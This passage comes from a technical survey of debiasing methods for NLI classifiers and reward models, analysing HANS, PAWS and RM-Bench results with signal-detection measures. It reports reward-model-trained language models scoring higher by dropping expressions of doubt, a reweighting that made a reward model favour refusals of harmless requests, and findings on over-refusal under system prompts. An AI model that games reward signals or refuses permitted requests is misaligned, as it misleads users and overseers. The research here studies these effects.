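| Ordinary | 96.9 | 9.8 | 0.29 | 1.58 | |
| Learned-mixin | 69.7 | 51.7 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 52.3 |
| Product of experts | 71.0 | 49.9 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 50.8 |
| Confidence regularization | 91.0 | 19.8 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 22.1 |

On this reading, none of the methods improved BERT's judgement on PAWS. Moving the threshold alone would have done slightly better than each of them, though the differences are too small to distinguish from variation between runs. All four models are poor at the task. With a neutral threshold, a content term of 0.28 gives 61% accuracy on each kind of case, compared with 50% for guessing.

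Judgement on ordinary Quora pairs seems to have got worse, since the same calculation gives a content term of 1.32 for ordinary BERT but 1.20 for confidence regularization, 1.19 for product of experts and 1.08 for learned-mixin.

### HANS: some training did improve judgement

The next table covers the word-overlap part of HANS. The groups' ordinary BERT models differ, so each method should be compared only with its own group's ordinary model.

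| Group and training | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Content term | Heuristic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Min:** ordinary | 96 | 28 | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| 101 swaps | 93 | 46 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 1,215 swaps | 77 | 73 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 405 swaps and passives | 92 | 64 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| **Clark:** ordinary | 96 | 49 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Learned-mixin | 96 | 55 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Reweighting | 68 | 77 | 0.60 | −0.14 |
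| Product of experts | 54 | 81 | 0.49 | −0.39 |
| **Karimi Mahabadi:** ordinary | 96 | 49 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Product of experts | 92 | 59 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Debiased focal loss | 85 | 71 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

The counterexamples that Min and colleagues added improved judgement. The first 101 swaps raised the content term by 0.11. Another 1,114 raised hard accuracy by 27 points but did not change the content term, so they only shifted the threshold. Training on the mixed set of swaps and passives gave lower hard accuracy than training on the largest set of swaps, but a much higher content term.

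Changing the training objective helped less. Learned-mixin's gain is so small that it could be due to rounding in the published accuracies. Clark and colleagues' product of experts had the highest accuracy on hard cases in the table, but also the lowest content term. Its heuristic term is negative, so word overlap now biased it towards "not implied". Rajaee and colleagues also trained models with product of experts, and the content term fell similarly on all of HANS, from 0.81 to 0.44 for BERT and from 1.06 to 0.69 for RoBERTa.

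The size of the apparent improvement in judgement depends heavily on the baseline. Min and colleagues' comparison table lists Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts at 94% and 62%, slightly different from the figures above. Those two percentages give a content term of 0.93, which looks like a large improvement over Min and colleagues' own baseline of 0.58 but is only a small one over the 0.86 of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' ordinary model. With the figures in the table above, the comparison with that ordinary model shows a small loss instead.

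Recent results for product of experts look better. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, the method raised BERT's average accuracy on the three hard parts of HANS from 5% to 33%. The overall scores imply that easy accuracy fell from 99.4% to 94.8%, so the content term rose from 0.45 to 0.59. Another difficulty, though, is that z changes very quickly near 100%. If ordinary BERT's easy accuracy had been 99.8%, its content term would have been 0.64 and the improvement would have disappeared.

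### What the calculation assumes

The formulas assume that the scores of easy and hard cases follow normal distributions with equal spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this with three language models on factual questions. If the spreads are equal, plotting z for one group's rate of "yes" answers against z for the other's as the threshold moves should give a line with a slope of 1. The measured slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84, so the spreads were unequal.

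Unequal spreads could change the conclusion about PAWS. Suppose ordinary BERT had slopes like these, with duplicates' scores more spread out than non-duplicates'. Moving its threshold until hard accuracy reached 50% would then leave easy accuracy at 78–88%. Product of experts got only 71%, so it would have made BERT's judgement worse. If non-duplicates' scores were instead more spread out, by the same ratios, moving the threshold would leave easy accuracy at 63% or less, and product of experts would have improved BERT's judgement.

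The scores may not be normally distributed either. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier signal-detection analysis, which suggested that belief's apparent effect on people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones might come from comparing raw acceptance rates. That comparison assumes that the rates for valid and invalid arguments rise along a straight line as the threshold moves, whereas the normal model predicts a curve.

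The straight line is sometimes right, and *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT* (2014) found an almost perfectly straight one when people judged "if–then" arguments. If BERT behaved the same way on PAWS, the sum of its easy and hard accuracies would be the right measure of judgement. That sum rose from 107 to 121 with either product of experts or learned-mixin, so both methods would have improved BERT's judgement.

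A developer can avoid these assumptions by saving the model's scores as well as its answers. Trying every threshold then shows all the pairs of easy and hard accuracy that the model can reach. If the debiased model's pair is among those the ordinary model could reach, debiasing has done no more than a change of threshold would. A useful summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen easy case scores higher than a randomly chosen hard one.

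#### Averages can hide differences

Averaging over sentence templates can make judgement look worse than it is. Suppose a model has a content term of 1 on two templates but leans towards "yes" on one (a heuristic term of 1) and towards "no" on the other (−1). Averaged across the two templates, its accuracy is 74% on both easy and hard cases, which gives a content term of 0.64. Some of the apparent loss from product of experts on HANS could therefore come from a threshold that varies between constructions. Averaging over training runs has a similar effect.

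Averages across constructions can also hide a new shortcut. After training with 1,215 swaps, BERT answered "entailment" on 67% of the easy passives and 87% of the hard ones, so its content term for passives is −0.34. A shifted threshold can't explain a negative value. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that sensitivity below chance means the evidence behind the answers is ordered the wrong way round. That fits the earlier suggestion that BERT had learned to answer "not implied" whenever the nouns changed places. A developer should therefore calculate both terms for each construction that has matching easy and hard cases.

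### Moving the threshold on purpose

Adjusting an ordinary model's threshold takes little compute and provides a baseline for any debiasing method. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) multiplied a trained model's score for each label by a separate constant. They chose the constants using validation images with group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

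| Dataset | Ordinary | Ordinary, rescaled | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 34.5 | 82.8 | 88.4 |
| Waterbirds | 76.3 | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| CivilComments | 54.5 | 65.5 | 67.7 |

On CelebA, rescaling the scores provided about nine tenths of the gain from group DRO. Even with 1% of the validation set, rescaling reached 79.2% worst-group accuracy, although results then varied a lot between runs. Like debiasing training, it raises worst-group accuracy but lowers average accuracy somewhat.

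Rescaling did less on Waterbirds, probably because its hard cases include both labels. Making the model more likely to answer "waterbird" helps with waterbirds on land but hurts with landbirds on water. Seo and Han therefore divided the images into 20 clusters by their internal features and chose separate constants for each. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.3%, about the same as with group DRO. The untreated network had evidently learned enough about the birds but needed different thresholds for different kinds of image.

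Training can also move a threshold without improving judgement, as Dong and colleagues showed with language models that decide whether an action is warranted. They added a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to make it more likely to act, then trained an unaltered copy to imitate the altered model's answers. On five other benchmarks, the AUC of the trained copies stayed within 0.02 of its original value. In the two models they report in detail, accuracy rose by up to five points on most benchmarks where the model originally acted too rarely. Across all four models, accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell where the model originally acted too often.

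For comparison, Dong and colleagues also trained the models on correct answers. This did improve judgement, raising accuracy on held-out questions of the same type by 17 to 24 points. But the improvement didn't carry over to the other benchmarks, where the changes were no clearer than after training on shuffled labels.

The same distinction applies to refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 language models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. Every model refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusing than under those that emphasised answering. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on how well models told safe requests from unsafe ones. A higher refusal rate on unsafe requests is therefore weak evidence of better judgement unless the test also includes safe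 requests.

#### A general preference for "no"

The heuristic term doesn't show whether a model's lean toward one answer comes from the cue or from a general preference for that answer. Dong and colleagues separated a preference for the word "No" from reluctance to act by reversing some questions, for instance asking whether using a tool would be a mistake. In four of 16 models, most of the apparent reluctance was a preference for "No". A developer working on word overlap can make a similar check by testing the model on pairs with less overlap.

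### The opposite bias at low overlap

Rajaee and colleagues did this for a BERT model trained on MNLI by sorting SNLI sentence pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They call the model's tendency to answer "not implied" when few words overlap reverse bias. The table shows the two terms calculated from their accuracies, with implied pairs as the easy cases and all other pairs as the hard ones.

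| Overlap | Implied (%) | Not implied (%) | Content term | Heuristic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 0.82 | 1.93 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 1.07 | −0.02 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 1.02 | −0.37 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 | 1.01 | −0.64 |
| Above 0 to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 0.99 | −0.85 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 0.98 | −0.68 |

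Below full overlap, the content term stays close to 1 while the heuristic term falls from 0.26 to −0.85 as overlap decreases, then rises slightly when no words overlap. BERT is therefore about equally good at telling implied pairs from the rest at most levels of overlap, but its threshold depends heavily on the overlap. The lean is much stronger at full overlap, the only case HANS tests, than in even the next group. The lower content term at full overlap may partly reflect wrong labels, since Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI has some noisy examples, especially among the rarer kinds of pair.

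The three debiasing methods tested (longer training, a second stage of training on "forgettable" examples, and product of experts) all improved accuracy on non-implied pairs with full overlap. But at low overlap, the debiased models performed much like the ordinary ones.

This result helps to rule out the explanation that the methods made the models less willing to answer "implied" in general, since accuracy on implied pairs with low overlap should then have fallen clearly too. The change seems to have been mostly specific to pairs with high overlap, but it could still be a shift in threshold for those pairs, with no improvement in judgement.

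### Debiased models still encode the cue

Debiasing often makes the cue easier to extract from a model's internal representations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect the cue from BERT's internal representation of a sentence pair. They measured how much the representation shortens a message stating which pairs have the cue. A compression of 1 means that the representation doesn't help, and higher values mean that the cue is easier to extract.

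| BERT, trained on MNLI | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS hard (%) | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 1.9 | | 1.9 | |
| Ordinary | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

(The focal-loss model used a small BERT as its bias-only model, and the product-of-experts model used one built from overlap features.)

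Both cues were easier to extract from all eight debiased models that Mendelson and Belinkov trained on MNLI than from ordinary BERT. Strengthening the focal loss made the cues even easier to extract. The pattern was less consistent on SNLI, where two methods improved accuracy on hard cases while making overlap slightly harder to extract. They also probed for nine linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject was singular or plural. Debiasing barely changed how easy these were to extract, so the probes give little sign that the models had learned more grammar.

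A probe can show that information is available in a model without showing that the model uses it. Laubrock found a clear example in six open-weight language models that judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in the wrong order.

Still, the probing results fit a threshold that depends on the cue, since a model has to detect word overlap to lean less towards "implied" when the words overlap. The results also mean that a developer can't assume the shortcut has gone for good, because the model still encodes the information the shortcut needs.

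Removing the cue from the representation can greatly reduce accuracy on easy cases. Ravuru and Srivastava tried LEACE, a method that erases whatever a linear classifier could use to detect a chosen property. It did well on the hard HANS cases, but its accuracy on the easy ones was only 72% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa, while most of the other methods stayed close to 100%.

### Transfer to other hard cases

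Better judgement should also help on hard cases unlike those in the training data. Min and colleagues' results allow a partial check, because one of the five hard overlap constructions in HANS swaps subject and object, as their added examples did. With 1,215 swaps, BERT got every case of that construction right. Accuracy on the other four rose from 30% to 66%, but accuracy on easy cases fell from 96% to 77%, so the content term went from 0.61 to 0.58. The swaps therefore improved judgement mostly on the construction that matched them. On the subsequence cases, the content term fell from 0.34 to 0.15, even though hard accuracy rose from 5% to 23%.

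Judgement did improve on conjunctions, which the swaps didn't include. Hard accuracy on them rose from 45% to 81% and easy accuracy fell from 83% to 66%, so the content term rose from 0.41 to 0.65. These averages again obscure the difference, because the loss on passives partly cancels the gain on conjunctions.

The model trained on the mixed set did better. Even if it also got every subject–object swap right, its accuracy on the other four hard constructions must average at least 55%, which gives a content term of at least about 0.77, compared with the original 0.61. However, the mixed set also included passives, so only three of those four constructions were new. On the subsequence cases, the model's content term was 0.31, slightly below ordinary BERT's.

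A dataset from another source is a broader test of transfer. Rajaee and colleagues used WANLI, a set of sentence pairs that the language model GPT-3 generated and people then filtered. Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy there from 56.9% to 71.6% and RoBERTa's from 59.7% to 73.4%, while the other two methods added less than three points. This is the best evidence for product of experts, and it conflicts with the lower content term for the same models on HANS. But they report only overall accuracy, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. If most pairs in WANLI have that merged label, answering "implied" less often would also raise the score. Separate accuracies for the two labels would show how much of the gain a moved threshold could explain.

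## Reward models: correcting a preference for length and formatting

Much recent debiasing research concerns reward models, which tend to give higher scores to long or heavily formatted responses. A pair of responses is an easy case for this shortcut if the better response is longer or more heavily formatted, and a hard case if the worse one is.

### How a reward model comes to prefer long answers

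A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between the two scores into a probability:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the actual preference. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

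A preference label doesn't show why people preferred a response. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer response wins 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets. If it wins 60% of the time, a reward model whose only input was length would minimise its loss by scoring the longer response 0.41 points higher, which corresponds to a 60% probability of winning.

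Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score. One reason may be that many scoring rules fit the same preferences, no matter how large the dataset is. Lamparth and colleagues point out that comparisons alone may therefore fail to separate a superficial feature from a real merit that tends to occur with it.

### RM-Bench

RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, measures how much a reward model relies on style. Its 1,327 prompts cover chat, code, mathematics and safety, and each has a correct and an incorrect answer. In chat, the incorrect answer contains inserted factual errors. Unit tests and known solutions determine which answers are correct in code and mathematics.

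Each answer exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

| Correct answer | Incorrect: short | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
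| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Style favours the correct answer in Easy comparisons and the incorrect one in Hard comparisons. In Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style, so accuracy there measures judgement fairly directly. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on all three.

The overall score is the average of the three groups, so a correction that loses ten points on Easy and gains ten on Hard leaves the overall score unchanged, although it may greatly change how the model behaves in use.

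### Retraining on reweighted pairs

Wang and colleagues reduced the style preference by changing how much each training pair counts. They used Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, and 74,508 preference pairs from a public dataset called Skywork. The method has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on all the pairs with equal weight.
2. Produce many slightly different versions of it by adding noise to its parameters while keeping them close to the original and a good fit to the training data.
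3. For each training pair, check across these versions whether a lower loss on that pair goes with a lower loss on Easy, Normal and Hard. This predicts what would happen if the pair counted for more.
4. Choose how the three losses should change, compute the weights that should produce that change, and train a new reward model with them.

Wang and colleagues' main target was (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy, a slightly lower one on Normal and a much lower one on Hard. Because they deliberately aimed for worse results on easy cases, the drop in Easy accuracy doesn't show how large a drop was necessary. The calculation also gave 5.3% of the pairs a negative weight. They swapped the labels on those pairs, training the model to prefer the response that people had rejected.

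The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark, but Wang and colleagues looked at its scores when choosing their settings.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Main target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Main target, refusal pairs kept at normal weight | 76.7 | 70.7 | 57.0 | 68.1 | 76.0 |
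| Finer target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the main target, the new model scored 14.2 points higher on Hard and 14.0 points lower on Easy. It breaks even when 50% of cases are hard, so it is better only for users who have more hard cases than easy ones.

#### Where the safety loss came from

The results with the main target varied widely between types of prompt:

| Prompts | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
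|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Harmful requests | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

In chat, Easy and Hard accuracy ended up equal, so the average preference for style had disappeared. But both were about eight points below Normal accuracy, so style must still have been affecting individual judgements, favouring the correct answer about as often as the wrong one. Nothing changed on code, where the model's Normal accuracy was barely above chance, so it had little besides style to base its judgements on.

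The worst result was on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For these requests, the reward model should score a full answer above a refusal. Full answers are usually longer, so a model that learns to penalise length may start to favour refusals.

Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs of the same kind, in which people had rejected a refusal and preferred an answer at least twice as long. These pairs made up under 3% of the data. Their average weight was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had swapped labels, so the retrained model was learning from hundreds of examples in which the refusal was marked as better. Length explains only part of the low weights, since pairs with a similar length gap but no rejected refusal had an average weight of 0.56.

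To test this explanation, they reset the weights of all 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained. The Easy loss on these requests shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the Normal loss from 16.8 to 4.5. Overall results on Easy, Normal and Hard also improved, and the RewardBench 2 score stayed the same (see the earlier table). At least some of the original Easy loss was therefore avoidable.

The finer target aims to raise the Easy loss, lower the Hard loss and leave Normal unchanged, separately for each of the five types of prompt. It almost eliminated the safety problem, with Easy accuracy on the harmless requests falling by only 1.7 points. But it swapped the labels of 18.1% of the training pairs and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. Because it comes from RM-Bench itself, some of its advantage on that benchmark may not carry over to other data.

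A simpler reweighting based only on the difference in length did much worse. In a single run, Easy accuracy was 46.3% and Hard accuracy was 72.0%, so the model favoured the plainer answer. RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues hadn't tuned the strength of this reweighting, so a milder version might have worked better.

Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors, but other models can reuse them. In a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family, the main target's weights lowered Easy accuracy by 17.7 points and raised Hard accuracy by 16.0. In a 27-billion-parameter model from that family, they lowered Easy accuracy by 16.0 points and raised Hard accuracy by 13.6. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is from another family, they lowered Easy accuracy by only 2.1 points and raised Hard accuracy by only 2.8.

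### Editing a reward model after training

Other methods alter the finished model or its scores instead of the training. They take much less compute to try, and a developer can turn them off.

#### Removing formatting features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (*SteerRM*, 2026) removed signs of Markdown from a reward model's internal activations. They used sparse autoencoders, which translate activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features match a recognisable pattern. For example, they found one that responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

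They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and looked for the features that Markdown most consistently activated. Most of these features were in the network's first few layers. Whenever the reward model scored a response, they set the ten strongest features to zero and converted the result back into ordinary activations.

Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, the correction raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1 and Normal accuracy by 1.0. In a mix of only Hard and Easy cases, the gain and loss cancel out when 59% of the cases are Easy.

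Sun and colleagues also tried features found in one reward model, Skywork, on the other five. The table compares these features with each model's own.

| Reward model | Easy: original | Easy: own features | Easy: borrowed | Hard: original | Hard: own features | Hard: borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 87.8 | 81.1 | 75.9 | 47.5 | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| URM | 83.9 | 78.3 | 72.7 | 53.7 | 61.0 | 67.9 |
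| Base-RM | 85.5 | 81.3 | 72.4 | 51.0 | 54.4 | 52.3 |
| Instruct-RM | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 43.8 | 50.1 | 52.0 |
| Tulu | 91.9 | 86.4 | 54.2 | 33.9 | 44.2 | 62.3 |

The borrowed features lowered Easy accuracy more than each model's own features did, most of all in Tulu. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu uses some of these features to judge clarity or structure. Tulu's Normal accuracy supports this, since it fell from 73.8% to 63.4% with borrowed features but only to 73.6% with its own. Both answers in a Normal comparison have the same style, so losing a style preference should have changed accuracy little.

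Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder edit, which did more damage. They measured the average difference in activations between the Markdown and plain versions and subtracted it without separating it into features. Skywork's Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, the highest of any of their edits, but its Easy accuracy fell to 20.8% and its Normal accuracy to 54.0%, close to guessing.

#### Correcting scores or neurons

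Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared two corrections for length with a new edit:

- **Length penalty:** subtract 0.001 points for each character in the response.
- **Length regression:** fit a smooth curve to the relation between length and score, then subtract the part of each score that the curve attributes to length.
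- **Neuron edit:** find neurons whose activity rises or falls with any of five cues (length, paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text), then fix their activity at its median value.

They tried all three on two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
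| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| | Length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| | Neuron edit | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| | Length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| | Neuron edit | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

The regression left FsfairX's overall score unchanged, but it raised Hard accuracy by about 30 points and lowered Easy accuracy by about as much. The neuron edit avoided nearly all of the Easy loss but helped little on Hard, and it slightly lowered FsfairX's Hard accuracy. It changed fewer than 0.1% of FsfairX's neurons and 1.7% of GRM's. The simple penalty had the best overall score on both models, so it is a useful baseline for more elaborate methods.

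The regression looked much better on RewardBench, an older benchmark. FsfairX's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.5% when the better response was longer, and rose from 77.9% to 86.0% when it was shorter. So testing on only one benchmark can miss an overcorrection that is obvious on another.

The regression probably overcorrects because it combines responses to different prompts. Reward models are used to compare responses to the same prompt, where the relation between length and score may be different. Lamparth and colleagues found this problem when they tested the regression on responses to AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts. When all prompts were pooled, the average strength of the correlation between length and score across five reward models fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But within individual prompts, all four of the stronger models favoured shorter responses after the regression.

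#### Editing only the final layer

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) edits only the last step of a reward model, which computes the score as a weighted sum of internal activations. For each of several attributes, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user, it finds the direction in which the activations change with the attribute and reduces the weights along that direction. For a new dataset, the method selects which attributes to correct without needing data on which responses people preferred.

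Across five reward models, editing the models raised Hard accuracy on RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%. Two methods that used further training raised it by only 4.2 and 2.0 points, so an edit can improve Hard accuracy more than retraining. However, the main comparison omits Easy accuracy, so it doesn't show any loss on easy cases that came with the gain on hard ones.

### Judgement or a changed preference for style?

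For a reward model, the heuristic term is the bonus the model gives to the favoured style. This term and the content term show whether a correction changed the model's judgement or only its preference for style.

| Reward model | Correction | Kind | Content term | Heuristic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| | Main target | Training | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| | Finer target | Training | 0.49 | 0.43 |
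| FsfairX | None | | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | Length penalty | Edit to scores | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| | Length regression | Edit to scores | 0.54 | −0.30 |
| | Neuron edit | Edit to activations | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Tulu | None | | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| | Own formatting features removed | Edit to activations | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| | Borrowed features removed | Edit to activations | 0.21 | −0.10 |

None of these corrections clearly improved judgement overall. The better ones reduced the preference for style and left the content term almost unchanged. The length regression overcorrected, changing FsfairX's heuristic term from 0.60 to −0.30. Removing borrowed features from Tulu slightly reversed the style preference and also damaged judgement, more than halving the content term.

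Normal accuracy provides a check on these figures, because the content term alone would predict it if style had the same effect in every comparison. For FsfairX, the content term predicts 72%, but the actual figure is 76%. The content term is probably too low because style has different effects on different prompts, as it did in the retrained Gemma model. The fall from 0.48 to 0.40 with the main target therefore overstates the loss of judgement, since Normal accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

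More and better training data can improve judgement itself. Wang and colleagues reproduce results for Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version scores 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. Its content term is 1.49, about three times the value for the models in the table, and its heuristic term is 0.39.

Curated data can overcorrect too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-V2 series, on school mathematics problems. They compared an incorrect answer of about 180 words with two correct ones, a concise one of about 170 words and a wordy one of about 480. A model that ignored length would choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. An older reward model did much better when the correct answer was wordy,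 but several newer ones did worse. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' result to training data selected to discourage a preference for long responses.

Removing the direction in the reward model's activations that separates wordy from concise correct answers reduced both the old preference for length and the new preference for brevity. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

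### What happens to language models trained on the corrected scores

A small preference in a reward model can have a large effect on the language model trained with it. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score ÷ β), where β is the strength of that penalty. If β is 0.1 and long responses get a bonus of 0.4 points, training multiplies the odds of a long response over an otherwise equal short one by e⁴, or about 55.

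Shinoda and colleagues tested how their corrections affected two language models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For about 60,000 prompts, each reward model picked the best and worst of five responses, and the researchers then trained the language model to prefer the best. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' responses with its own. The win rate is the percentage of the trained model's responses that GPT-4 Turbo judged better than its own, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts this for response length. The table shows the results with FsfairX.

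| Correction | Llama: change in length | Llama: win rate | Llama: length-controlled | Gemma: change in length | Gemma: win rate | Gemma: length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.7 | 37.8 | | 58.6 | 55.3 |
| Length penalty | −21% | 46.9 | 44.0 | −17% | 54.6 | 61.0 |
| Length regression | −19% | 47.1 | 43.1 | −21% | 51.3 | 60.6 |
| Neuron edit | −1% | 51.2 | 39.5 | 0% | 60.5 | 57.8 |

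Both length corrections made responses shorter, lowered the raw win rate and raised the length-controlled win rate. Whether the language models improved depends on whether the judge's preference for longer responses was justified. The neuron edit raised both rates a little, but some of that gain may be chance variation between training runs, because the edit barely changed how often FsfairX scored the longer response higher (63.2% before, 63.4% after).

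GRM's results show why a fixed benchmark isn't enough. With the length penalty, GRM still favoured the more elaborate style on RM-Bench (heuristic term 0.48). But when it ranked the language models' own responses, its top choice was longer than its bottom choice only 26% of the time, down from 55% before the correction. Gemma trained on these rankings wrote shorter responses than it had before any of this training.

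Edited scores have also worked well for training language models. Liu and colleagues trained two small models with the original and edited versions of the reward model Mistral-7B, and asked Claude Sonnet 5 to judge the results. Qwen3-4B's responses averaged 331 words with the original scores and 285 with the edited ones, and their quality rating rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. For Llama 3.2 3B, the edit cut the average length from 318 words to 291 and left quality almost the same. Both models also became less sycophantic.

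### Pressure moving to other biases

The length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, described earlier, is the clearest evidence that correcting one preference can strengthen another. They trained Llama 3.2 3B four times at each of three penalty strengths. The table compares no penalty with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
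| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Expressions of doubt make a response longer, so a length penalty discourages them. Reward models already discourage them. Fein and colleagues added phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers, and all five of their reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged one. A language model trained with a length penalty can therefore shorten its responses and raise its score by leaving out expressions of doubt.

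A length penalty could also favour sycophancy, because sycophantic responses may be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In their training experiment, though, the length penalty didn't significantly change sycophancy.

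Shinoda and colleagues' results contain a smaller example. When Gemma learned from GRM's choices, its responses averaged 0.50 exclamation marks without a correction, 0.66 with the length penalty and 0.62 with the regression. The same corrections to FsfairX did not increase exclamation marks, so the effect depends on the reward model.

The effect of a correction also depends on the language model being trained. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed benchmark can't reveal such shifts, using one reward model, one correction and four starting language models. The correction worked with the first model, worked but strengthened another bias with the second, shifted the pressure harmfully with the third and overcorrected with the fourth. The researchers also surveyed 30 published studies of such corrections and found none that measured enough other biases after training to rule out one bias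 replacing another.

Training a reward model on several qualities at once may make it harder for a language model to earn high scores by substituting length or formatting for quality. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this. One of its baselines, ODIN, learns separate scores for quality and length. The paper's own method learns from ordinary preferences together with ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The researchers used each reward model to train a small language model on unfamiliar prompts, and a larger reward model scored the results in place of human judges. These scores fell as training with ODIN went on, but rose with the joint method. The evidence is useful but limited, since the larger reward model may itself be biased towards certain styles.

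### When length is evidence of quality

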